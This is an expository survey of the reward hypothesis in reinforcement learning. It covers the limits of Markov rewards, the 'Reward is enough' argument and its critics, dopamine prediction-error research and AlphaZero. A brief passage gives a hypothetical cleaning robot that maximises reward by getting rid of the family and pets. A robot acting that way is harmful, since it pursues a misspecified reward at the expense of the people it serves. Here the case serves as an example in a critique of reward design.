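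Bowling and colleagues point out that this goal conflicts with their assumption that policies leading to the same histories are equally good. In their view, preferences about outcomes that cannot occur are not goals. Alice might still have a reason for her preference, since she may care what a robot would do in a fire even if there is no fire during its training. If there is any chance that Bob starts in the right state, the two policies lead to different histories and a reward can distinguish them.

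Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a wider family of such goals, which they call modal tasks. One requires the agent to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. Suppose that a robot walks through a door that locks behind it. This is acceptable only if the building has a second exit, but the robot's history up to that point may be identical with or without one.

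Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same order as the modal task. But no single reward does this in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. A designer with a floor plan could find every dead end and give a reward of −1 for entering it. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. They propose a reward that takes the environment's transition probabilities as an extra input, so that the designer can write "−1 for entering a dead end" once and use it in every environment. The agent then needs a model of its environment to work out its reward.

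Modal instructions are useful when training differs from reality. If a simulator understates some danger, a robot that has learned to avoid unsafe states may still pass very close to them. A robot that has learned to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state has a margin for error.

### Attitudes to risk

An agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a sure 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Many people would take the 5. Economists usually model this caution by applying a function that flattens as the total grows. With a square root, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66 (half of √11).

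This kind of caution obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the choice it favors depends on what the agent already has. If the agent starts with 100, the safe choice is worth √105, or about 10.25, while the gamble is worth the average of √111 and √100, or about 10.27, so the gamble is now better. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for fixed discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all histories in the same order, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. A designer therefore cannot turn the return into its square root, its logarithm or any other nonlinear function of it by rewriting the rewards.

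The fix is to keep a running total in the state and set each reward to the increase in the total's square root. The first 100 then gives a reward of 10, and the next 100 gives about 4.14. Abel and Ho mention recent work on such "stock-augmented" agents, which can also pursue other goals, like keeping the return within a certain range.

A reward can express one form of risk aversion without memory if the discount can vary by transition. Suppose an undiscounted total of G is worth 1 − 2⁻ᴳ. A total of 1 is worth 0.5, a total of 2 is worth 0.75, and each further unit closes half the remaining gap to 1. If every transition that adds 1 to the total has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, two such transitions are worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, as required. Skalse and Abate count this exponential risk aversion as impossible to express because they keep the discount fixed, but for undiscounted totals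 it satisfies all five of Bowling and colleagues' axioms.

A penalty on variance is harder to express with a single reward. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer scores a policy by its average total minus λ times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. This second policy scores higher when 1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ, or when λ is above 2. The agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

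Bowling and colleagues classify this as another violation of the fifth axiom, which a richer state can fix. That works in this environment because the designer can reward the agent for choosing the opposite of the first reward. But this new reward function does not express her goal in general. If the first reward were always 1, she would want the agent to choose 1 again, since a guaranteed total of 2 has no variance, yet the new function would still reward it for choosing 0.

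The underlying problem is a violation of independence. With λ at 3, a certain 2 scores 2 and a certain 1 scores 1, but an even chance of either scores only 0.75. Replacing half the chance of a 1 with a chance of a 2 therefore lowers the score, which cannot happen with an expected sum, however much memory is added. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues make the same point with the Allais paradox, the earlier case of the sure prize and the gamble.

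### Limits on an average

Many practical goals involve maximising one quantity while keeping another within bounds. Suppose a delivery firm wants to maximise profit, r₁, provided that its expected energy saving against budget, r₂, is at least 0. It has three options and can also toss a coin to choose between them.

| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
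| B | 5 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Even mix of A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even mix of B and C | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |

The firm prefers A to B because B is over budget. By independence, it should still prefer A's mix to B's when each is mixed with C in the same proportions. But the mix of B and C is within budget and earns more than the mix of A and C, so the firm prefers it. Continuity fails too. The firm ranks A above C and C above B, so some mix of A and B should be exactly as good as C. But any chance of B, however small, puts the mix over budget and makes it worse than C, while A on its own is better than C.

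Penalising energy use by maximising r₁ + w × r₂ cannot reproduce the firm's ranking for any weight w. Ranking A above B requires w to be more than 4, and ranking the mix of B and C above the mix of A and C requires it to be less than 4. No weight even makes the firm's best option, the even mix of B and C, the only one with the highest score. When w is 2.5, B, C and all their mixes tie, including B alone, which is over budget. B alone scores highest at lower weights, and C alone at higher ones. Algorithms for constrained problems therefore keep the second reward separate. A common method is to adjust the weight during training, raising it while the agent is over budget and lowering it while the agent is under budget.

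Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that such limits can express Alice's opposite-actions task without memory. Action 1 earns 0 on each of two rewards, and action 2 earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. An acceptable policy must have returns of at least 2 on the first and −8 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking action 2 gives returns of 10 and −10, which violates the second limit, and never taking it gives 0 and 0, which violates the first. Taking it in only one of the two states gives about 5 and −5, which satisfies both limits.

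The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to each state-action pair. A single reward with a threshold draws one straight boundary through this space. The four policies form the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners, so separating them from the others takes two boundaries. Miura proves that enough rewards with thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided no unacceptable policy has the same discounted visits as an acceptable one. The number of rewards needed never exceeds the number of unacceptable policies.

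Miura suggests that such tasks violate independence, whereas Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom. They differ because they count different things as outcomes. An even mix of the two acceptable policies produces the same average visits as an even mix of the two unacceptable ones, so independence fails if only visits matter. But the two mixes produce different histories, so independence can hold if histories matter, and adding memory then lets a reward express the goal.

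### Several objectives and absolute priorities

A designer with several rewards needs a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. They compare this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the preferences of the group and its members all obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is.

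One rule that is not a weighted sum is to maximise the expected reward of whoever is worst off. If a robot can give 10 to one of two people and nothing to the other, the worse-off person expects 0 whichever one it favours. If it tosses a coin to choose, each expects 5. Under this rule the coin toss is better than either option, although the two options are equally good, which violates independence. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward can express this rule. The same is true of rules that count how many targets a policy meets, maximise one reward subject to a minimum on another, or put the rewards in strict order of priority.

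A strict order of priority violates only the continuity axiom. Suppose a designer wants a robot to avoid injuring people above all else and to collect cans only as a secondary aim. If she sets a penalty of 1,000 for an injury, a shortcut that earns 2 more reward and adds a one-in-1,000 chance of injury is worth taking, because the added risk lowers the expected reward by only 1. A penalty of 10,000 rules out that shortcut, but not one that earns the same 2 and adds a one-in-10,000 chance of injury. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, some penalty is large enough to make the right policy best, but no penalty is large enough for every environment.

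Shakerinava and colleagues express this kind of priority in an axiom they call Safety First. One outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without one. To represent such preferences, they extend a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner showed that without continuity, preferences still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares two lists as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second number only if the first numbers are equal. With memorylessness added, the utility of an event e followed by a future τ becomes

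u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

This is the usual sum of a reward and a discounted future, except that u and r are lists and the discount Γ is a matrix. The matrix's form prevents lower priorities from influencing higher ones. In the safety case, each list has two entries, one for safety and one for ordinary reward. In an example with four steps to go, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another starting point, where both directions are equally safe, it goes for the reward.

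Exact ties in safety are common in small examples but rare in practice. If every movement of a real robot carries a slightly different risk of injury, the second entry never matters, and the safest choice may be to stay on the charger. Some algorithms avoid this by giving each priority some slack, so that the next one can decide between options that are nearly tied. This makes them more practical, but the priorities are no longer absolute.

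### Values that resist comparison

A single reward cannot express some goals because they violate completeness, the requirement that the person who holds a goal rank all the outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared at all. She writes that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass.

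Declining to rank two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two careers should choose whichever comes with an extra £10. A person who is still undecided after that offer was not indifferent. A scalar reward cannot represent the absence of a ranking, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues allow for such gaps in their 2021 definitions. Alice can leave some pairs of policies unranked, and a reward counts as expressing her ordering if it agrees with every comparison she did make. But the reward also ranks the pairs she left unranked, and an agent maximising it will act on those rankings as readily as on the ones she intended.

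### Refutation or irrationality

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version of their paper, Skalse and Abate claim to have disproved the hypothesis with tasks that are "both natural and intuitive to describe". The later title mentions only limitations, but the theorems are much the same. Their argument depends on requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one best. They defend this requirement by arguing that training on complex tasks seldom finds the best policy.

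The opposing answer is that the goals themselves are at fault. Bowling and colleagues write that constrained problems do not always respect their notion of "goals and purposes", and there is a good argument for this view. Suppose a coin toss will give the delivery firm either C or a choice between A and B. Before the toss, its manager plans to choose B, since the mix of B and C is within budget and earns 2.5. If the toss gives her the choice, C is no longer available and B alone is over budget, so she picks A instead. She abandons her best plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened, and it is hard to describe an agent that reliably does this as pursuing one goal.

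The manager could answer that the budget covered both sides of the coin, so she should stick to B. A firm can reasonably overspend on busy days and save on quiet ones, but it usually budgets for the total it actually spends over the year. A ranking of whole years by profit, with every overspent year at the bottom, can obey independence, and a Markov reward can express it if the state includes a running total of spending. The original goal causes trouble because it limits average spending across possible outcomes, most of which never happen.

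People sometimes care about the chances themselves as well as the outcomes. Tossing a coin for the last dose of a medicine seems fairer than giving it to a favourite, although one patient goes without either way. A defender of the axioms can reply that receiving the dose after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism, and can record that difference in the state. This reply is reasonable in any single case, but if we can always redescribe the outcomes until a goal obeys the axioms, no goal could be a counterexample to the hypothesis.

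The charge of irrationality is much weaker against absolute priorities. An agent that always puts safety first can have complete and transitive preferences that obey independence, so it cannot be drawn into a cycle of trades and does not undo its own plans. It violates continuity because it will not give up any safety for any amount of something else. Calling that irrational assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another. This is the clearest case of a coherent goal that no scalar reward can express. Goals that a reward cannot express only because the state leaves out relevant history do little harm to the hypothesis, since a larger state would fix the problem.

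### Reward as one language for goals

Abel and Ho instead treat reward as one of several languages for expressing goals, alongside constraints, priorities, temporal logic and programs that compute rewards. The best choice depends partly on what each language can express and partly on how easily an agent can compute with it. Markov rewards express less than many of the others, but they suit dynamic programming, which works backwards from later values to earlier ones and is the basis of most existing algorithms.

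Languages also differ in how well they combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat heading for a large piece of cheese. It has learned one detour to a small blue piece and another to a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes could send it straight to the large piece, past both small ones. To get both small pieces, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, go further and call the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress in complex planning problems. Their agents have no reward function. They maximise the probability of reaching a goal without violating a constraint, and among equally reliable policies they choose the fastest. Maximising this probability still fits the Markov Reward Theorem, because the equation for it has the form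 of a reward plus a discounted future. The reward is the chance of succeeding now, and the discount is the chance of neither succeeding nor failing yet. Ringstrom and Schrater's method also predicts which goal the agent is likely to reach, when, and which constraint it might break on the way. A designer can check these predictions and reuse them for a new task, which she could not do if the agent stored only a single expected return.

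## The argument that reward is enough for general intelligence

Even if some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, an agent might become intelligent by pursuing one simple reward in a world where that reward is hard to get. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton of the AI company DeepMind make this argument in *Reward is enough*. Researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling images correctly for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and his co-authors propose that a single objective, maximising reward, could produce all of these abilities. They offer examples and reasoning but no new experiments or theorems.

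### From a simple reward to many abilities

The first example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel that is rewarded for being less hungry. To limit its hunger, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember those places and mislead other squirrels about them. It gets no separate reward for perception, planning or memory. The second example is a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness, which a person might judge by inspecting the kitchen now and then. The robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where they are, predict future mess from conversation and encourage young children to make less of it.

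The argument has five steps:

1. An agent tries to obtain as much of a single reward as it can, with limited memory, computing power and time.
2. Its environment is so complex that obtaining a lot of even a simple reward takes perception, memory, planning, social skill and other abilities.
3. An agent that obtains a lot of reward in such an environment must therefore have these abilities.
4. A sufficiently powerful agent can learn to obtain a lot of reward by trial and error.
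5. Such an agent, placed in a rich environment, would therefore develop general intelligence.

The weaker claim, which Silver and colleagues call the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving reward. It depends only on steps 1 to 3 and leaves open whether evolution, a programmer or a learning algorithm produced the behaviour. The stronger claim, which they call a conjecture, is that learning by trial and error could produce general intelligence. Someone could accept the weaker claim and still doubt that any learning algorithm will find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

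They also suggest that the choice of reward matters little. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help, or even build a corporation. Their best evidence from an existing system is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose only reward in Go was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them, whereas AlphaZero learned them together. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

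### How each ability might arise

Researchers usually train perception by minimising the number of wrong labels. But mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for a swimmer than for a walker, and a count of wrong labels doesn't reflect that difference. Reward can account for both the danger of a mistake and the effort of looking. An animal that turns its head to check for predators uses energy and time it could have used for feeding, so it has to judge when a look is worthwhile.

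Silver and colleagues explain social intelligence by treating other agents as part of the environment. Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. A reward maximiser would exploit this weakness, but would have to become less predictable if the opponent adapted.

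On this view, speaking is a way of acting on other agents. An agent that understands the warning "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" can get a dog to bring it things. Negotiating for food or explaining how to grow it takes far more complex language. Silver and colleagues granted that predicting text had brought great progress by 2021, but they doubted that it would be enough, because people use language for particular purposes and in situations that no collection of text covers.

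Generalisation usually means applying a solution from one problem to another. Silver and colleagues describe it as applying experience from past states to future ones within a single life. For example, a fruit-eating animal may come across a new tree every day, and may also face injury or drought. Silver and colleagues treat imitation similarly. A baby watching its mother has no record of her muscle movements and has a different body, so it must work out what to copy. It may do better to copy her choice of food than her hand movements.

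Some knowledge has to be innate. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn what lions do. But no animal could be born with all the knowledge it might need in both the Arctic and Africa, so a varied world also favours learning.

These examples explain why an ability would be useful, but step 2 requires more than that. An ability can bring in reward and still use more resources than that reward justifies. Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, gives the example of web-building spiders in *Reward is not enough: can we liberate AI from the reinforcement learning paradigm?* They are very sensitive to vibration but see poorly, because better eyes would not help an animal that hunts with a web enough to justify the resources they would need. Glukhov goes too far in treating such trade-offs as fatal to the idea of a single reward, since a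 single reward can reflect both the benefits and the drawbacks of an ability. But the spider shows that maximising reward in a rich world may require only a narrow set of abilities.

### How much experience learning would take

Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how much an agent can learn from a given amount of experience. They write that the speed of learning depends on the environment, the algorithm and the algorithm's inductive biases (built-in assumptions that make a learner favour some solutions over others). They also accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

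Even so, "Reward Is Enough" argues that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to increase its reward, it must eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. This is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose the pebble collector gathers 100 pebbles a day on the nearest beach. A quarry would yield 10,000 a day, but the agent would collect nothing during the month it took to build. An agent that keeps only the small changes that immediately increase its reward will stay on the beach forever. To get to the quarry, it must either plan ahead or explore for a long time while earning less reward, and a reward for pebbles does not enable it to do either.

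Silver and colleagues reply to the worry that a single number carries too little information by pointing out that an agent whose only objective is reward can still learn from everything it observes. It can learn to predict what will happen next and use those predictions to plan. It can also estimate the future reward from each situation, which lets it learn long before the reward arrives.

"Reward Is Enough" rejects learning from a fixed set of data as an alternative, because such learning works only for problems that the data already largely solve. Recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can test its ideas and find out where its knowledge is wrong.

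### Whether the claim is trivial

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the argument circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and achieving goals means maximising reward, then it follows by definition that maximising reward takes intelligence. He compares this to a joke in Molière, where a character says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton comes close to conceding the point in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) by saying that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

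The claim has more content when it is about particular abilities. We can test whether an agent recognises objects or follows a conversation without knowing what its reward is, so we could find evidence against the claim, such as a squirrel that keeps itself well fed without memory. Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can in principle produce any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. Their stronger hypothesis is that grammar will also emerge from rewards unrelated to grammar.

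The hypothesis is harder to test on people and animals, because someone can usually think of a suitable reward after the fact. Glukhov points out that people still start companies even though a typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain. A defender could add a sense of calling to the reward, but if any motive can be added, no career could count against the hypothesis. Roitblat cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who argued that not every feature exists because it was useful. Their example was the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice, which are there because the architect chose arches. Some human abilities may also be by-products.

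The stronger claim is a prediction about machines, but it is too loose for any single failure to refute. It covers "powerful" agents in "complex" environments, perhaps using algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, so a defender can blame a failed experiment on the algorithm or the environment. A success would support the claim, and a long run of failures by increasingly capable learners would make it less plausible.

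Behaving intelligently is also different from thinking. In "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward", Abel and colleagues ask whether reward can induce the right attributes of cognition as well as behaviour. An agent that has memorised the right response to every situation receives as much reward as one that understands what it is doing. Silver and colleagues' best answer is that memorising fails in a rich environment, where there are far more possible situations than any agent could store. This answer does not apply to narrow tasks, where high reward is poor evidence of understanding.

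### Whether the environment and the learner do the work

Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has made available. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, whatever the reward. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, a way of representing the board and a method for searching through possible moves, so it never had to learn that players take turns or that it could not pile up the stones. He sees the same hidden help in the behaviourists' experiments on pigeons, because the birds would peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward.

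Sutton answered a similar objection in the AIhub interview by saying that reward is enough "for the problem", not for the solution. On this view, a designer needs no objective besides reward but still needs a learning algorithm and an environment. This answers Roitblat, but it makes the paper's title sound bolder than its argument. A reader might reasonably take the title to mean that the hard part is done, when researchers still have to work out how to build the learner.

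Selection can also produce things that nobody supplied. An agent with 10 basic movements has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 movements, and its designer will have thought of almost none of them. Bats got their sonar through selection acting on random variation. Useful sequences are rare and hard to find, so the learner's built-in assumptions matter a great deal.

Glukhov thinks that no such search could produce certain inventions, and he takes his example from protecting messages against errors. The simplest method is to send each bit several times and let the receiver take a majority vote. If each copy has a 10% chance of arriving wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A block code adds a few check bits to a group of bits, so the receiver can find and repair errors with much less repetition. Glukhov accepts that optimisation could find the best number of copies,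 but he says it could never invent block codes. He gives no proof. If an agent could try different programs for encoding messages, a block code would earn more reward than repetition, and whether the agent found one would depend on how it searched.

### The charge of behaviourism

Behaviourism was a movement in psychology that explained what animals and people do by their history of rewards and punishments, with little reference to their minds. Its best-known figure, B. F. Skinner, extended the explanation to language in 1957, and the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked it two years later. Glukhov argues that *Reward is enough* revives the same theory but calls stimuli "states", responses "actions" and reinforcement "reward". Silver and colleagues answer that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets an agent construct and use internal state. Glukhov replies that even Skinner allowed for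 internal states but gave them a minor role.

Glukhov's comparison is historically fair. Sutton traces his interest in reinforcement learning to the study of animal learning, and he told AIhub that he had not studied the behaviourism controversy carefully. But the objection that most damaged Skinner's account applies only partly to reinforcement learning. Chomsky imagined someone looking at a painting and saying "Dutch". Skinner had to suppose that some feature of the painting had previously been paired with a reward for saying that word, yet the person could equally have said "hideous" or changed the subject. An agent with a model of the world doesn't need such a history, because it can compose a new sentence by predicting that the sentence will have a useful effect.

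Reward still explains rather little about how children learn to speak. Stephen Hanson, who interviewed Sutton, gives the familiar example of a child who says "we go to the store", hears the correct "we went" and keeps saying "go". Silver and colleagues can attribute what reward doesn't explain to innate knowledge and learning by observation, since they allow for both. But the more they attribute to innate knowledge, the less the example supports their stronger claim about learning by trial and error.

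### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, an engineer normally supplies the reward. Glukhov objects that a robot rewarded only for cleanliness could earn a high reward by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. A person would have to add constraints, and the robot's good behaviour would then owe much to that person's intelligence. This is a serious objection to the robot as a product but a weaker one to the hypothesis, because the robot would need plenty of intelligence to carry out such a harmful plan.

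Animal intelligence seems to have arisen without an engineer, and Silver and colleagues describe its development in two stages. First, natural selection can be seen as maximising reproductive success over many generations, which accounts for a newborn animal's brain. The animal then learns during its life by maximising an internal reward, such as relief from hunger, which tends to help it reproduce.

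Glukhov denies that evolution maximises anything. He notes that plants and bacteria make up most of the living matter on Earth, that most genetic variation makes no difference to fitness and that evolution does not necessarily produce more complex organisms. The comparison with plants is only partly relevant, because fitness measures how well an organism reproduces compared with rivals in its own population. But bacteria have lived in the same complex environment as humans for far longer without developing anything like human intelligence, so a complex environment and a simple measure of success are not enough on their own.

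The two stages also involve different learners. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out that animals seek food, company and sex without needing any idea of reproduction as a goal. If reproductive success was the reward, a population responded to it over billions of years, while each animal inherited the resulting brain and pursued other things. Evolution is therefore reasonable evidence that selection for a single quantity can lead to intelligence, but poor evidence that one agent could become intelligent by learning from scratch.

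In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon look further into where rewards come from. Some biologists derive rewards from homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps quantities such as temperature and acidity near fixed levels. But evolution set those levels, and evolution needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon place the starting point in chemistry, in a system where one process produces catalysts and another forms a container around them, so that each preserves the conditions the other needs. In their view, such a system acts on its own behalf, whereas a machine with an engineer's reward has only goals borrowed from the engineer. They admit that they have not shown how such a process could start evolution inside a brain. They may be right about agency, but an agent can pursue someone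 else's goals intelligently, as an employee can.

They also argue that evolution violates two of Bowling and colleagues' five axioms. They say completeness fails because no single scale ranks organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution as a whole has a goal, but it has little bearing on the goals of any one organism, because an organism never has to choose which species to be.

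Their case against independence does concern individuals. An animal that gathers food while keeping its expected risk of death below a limit has the same kind of goal as a firm that limits its average spending. No single reward can express this kind of goal. Suppose feeding in the open brings 10 units of food a day with a 2% risk of death, while feeding under cover brings 4 units with no risk. If the animal may risk 1% a day on average, its best policy is to feed in the open on half its days, chosen at random.

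It isn't clear that real animals have risk budgets. An animal that maximises the food it eats over its life has a reason to avoid death, because it would lose all its future meals. If those meals are worth 200 units, the daily risk in the open is an expected loss of 4, and the open is better because the extra food there is worth 6. If they are worth 400, the expected loss is 8 and cover is better. The animal might also go into the open only when it is very hungry. An observer who saw it there on half of all days could not easily tell which kind of goal it had.

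### One reward or several

Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising reward can produce intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number. They agree that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and basic communication, but think the rest of social life and language involves conflicting aims, such as persuading someone today without losing their trust. Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

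Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights cannot pick out every sensible compromise. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places. The first offers 10 units of food and no water, the second offers 10 units of water and no food, and the third offers 4 of each. If food and water each have a weight of one half, the first two places score 5 and the third scores 4. Shifting weight towards food or water raises the score of the first or second place and leaves the third at 4. No weighted sum gives the third place the highest score, although it may be the only one where the animal can survive.

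However, a scalar reward does not have to be a weighted sum if the state includes running totals, which an animal's body already keeps. If the animal's reward at the end of the day is the smaller of its totals for food and water, the third place scores 4 and the others score 0. Vamplew and colleagues cite the fact that the brain values food more highly when an animal is hungry as evidence against a single objective, but a scalar reward can do the same if the state includes hunger. Hamidi and Deacon concede for this reason that having several drives does not by itself defeat the reward hypothesis. Goals that break the axioms, such as absolute priorities, are still exceptions.

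Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument about flexibility. An agent that learns separately how much food and how much water each place offers can change its plans as soon as its priorities change, while an agent that has learned only one overall score for each place may have to start again. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might learn to track food and water separately because doing so was useful, but they consider it more practical to build the separation in from the start. Hamidi and Deacon cite experiments by Dulberg and colleagues in which artificial agents with several competing "selves" outperformed agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. Such results are good reasons to design agents with several rewards, but they do not show that a single reward could never produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues also object, separately,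 that a single reward is unsafe.

### Dopamine and the brain's learning signals

If brains learned from a single number, they would be a working example of an intelligent system that does so. The best candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, the activity of these neurons is strikingly similar to a quantity in temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning method. This quantity is the reward prediction error:

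δ = R + γV(next) − V(now),

where V is the return that the learner expects from a situation. If an animal expects juice worth 0.6 and gets juice worth 1, with nothing further to come, the error is 0.4. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises the standard findings. Dopamine neurons fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected, at their normal rate when it is fully expected, and less when an expected reward fails to arrive.

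Schultz (2024) argues in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* that the dopamine signal for reward prediction error drives animals towards ever better rewards. An animal that expects four drops of juice and gets six has a prediction error of two. Once it has learned to expect six, it needs eight to produce the same signal. Monkeys and rodents also repeat actions that lead to stimulation of their dopamine neurons, so the signal appears to cause learning as well as accompany it.

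Vamplew and colleagues object that a prediction error is not a reward, and that one error signal can serve many different objectives. They are right that a common error signal would not prove that the brain has a single goal. More recent studies also suggest that the signal is less uniform than it seemed. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* cites 2024 work by Lee and colleagues in which individual dopamine neurons carry different errors for different features of a situation. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes this model as one in which each neuron calculates its error from only some of what the animal perceives. For example, if one neuron's inputs predict a reward of 0.7 from a light and another's predict 0.2 from a tone, a reward of 1 produces errors of 0.3 and 0.8.

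The neurons in this model compute different errors because they use different information to predict reward, but there can still be only one reward. The model is therefore weaker evidence for several objectives than it first appears. Other studies report dopamine responses to errors that are not about the value of a reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats during sensory preconditioning, a task in which animals first learn that one neutral cue follows another and later learn that a cue predicts a reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as the rewards. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* describes earlier work in which dopamine neurons in rats and humans responded when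 an expected reward was replaced by a different one of equal value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report a dopamine signal about actions that does not depend on value.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the original theory has to change. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* contrasts the varied dopamine activity during movement with the prediction error response, which differs between neurons in only one scalar parameter. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* shows in a computer model that dopamine could carry several error values at once, but it does not show that this happens in a living brain. *The phantastic organ* interprets dopamine as a signal of confidence in a plan. An unexpected reward would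 raise that confidence, so this theory and the original often predict the same response.

Evidence that dopamine teaches animals about neutral cues suggests that the brain does not learn only from reward. This is compatible with *Reward is enough*, which allows an agent to learn from anything it observes as long as reward is its objective. Even a perfect scalar signal in the brain would not establish the stronger claim that reward is enough for general intelligence in machines. Evolution has already equipped the brain with senses, drives and ways of learning, while an artificial agent may start with none of these or with different ones. The biology can suggest designs for artificial agents, such as separate predictions for separate features, but only experiments on the agents can show how far they get with a single reward.

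## How far systems have got by learning from reward alone

Learning from reward alone has worked best in board games, where programs have become stronger than any person without studying human games. Reward has also greatly improved language models, but only after they had learned from a vast amount of human text, which makes it harder to tell how much of their ability comes from reward.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

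AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, began by learning from records of earlier games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero started with the rules, a method for searching ahead, a neural network with random weights and a reward that depended only on whether it won, drew or lost.

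AlphaZero's network takes a board position, gives each move a probability based on how promising it looks, and predicts how the game will end. Before each move, AlphaZero uses these estimates to simulate many continuations, favouring moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. This search produces a new probability for each move, usually better than the network's own. AlphaZero uses the new probabilities to pick its move, and plays both sides until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its prediction is closer to the actual result and its move probabilities are closer to those from the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60%, training raises the network's probability for that move.

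AlphaZero's reward is only one number per game, but its network also learns from the search, which provides a target for every legal move in every position of the game. The search can do this only because AlphaZero has the exact rules and can simulate moves without committing to them.

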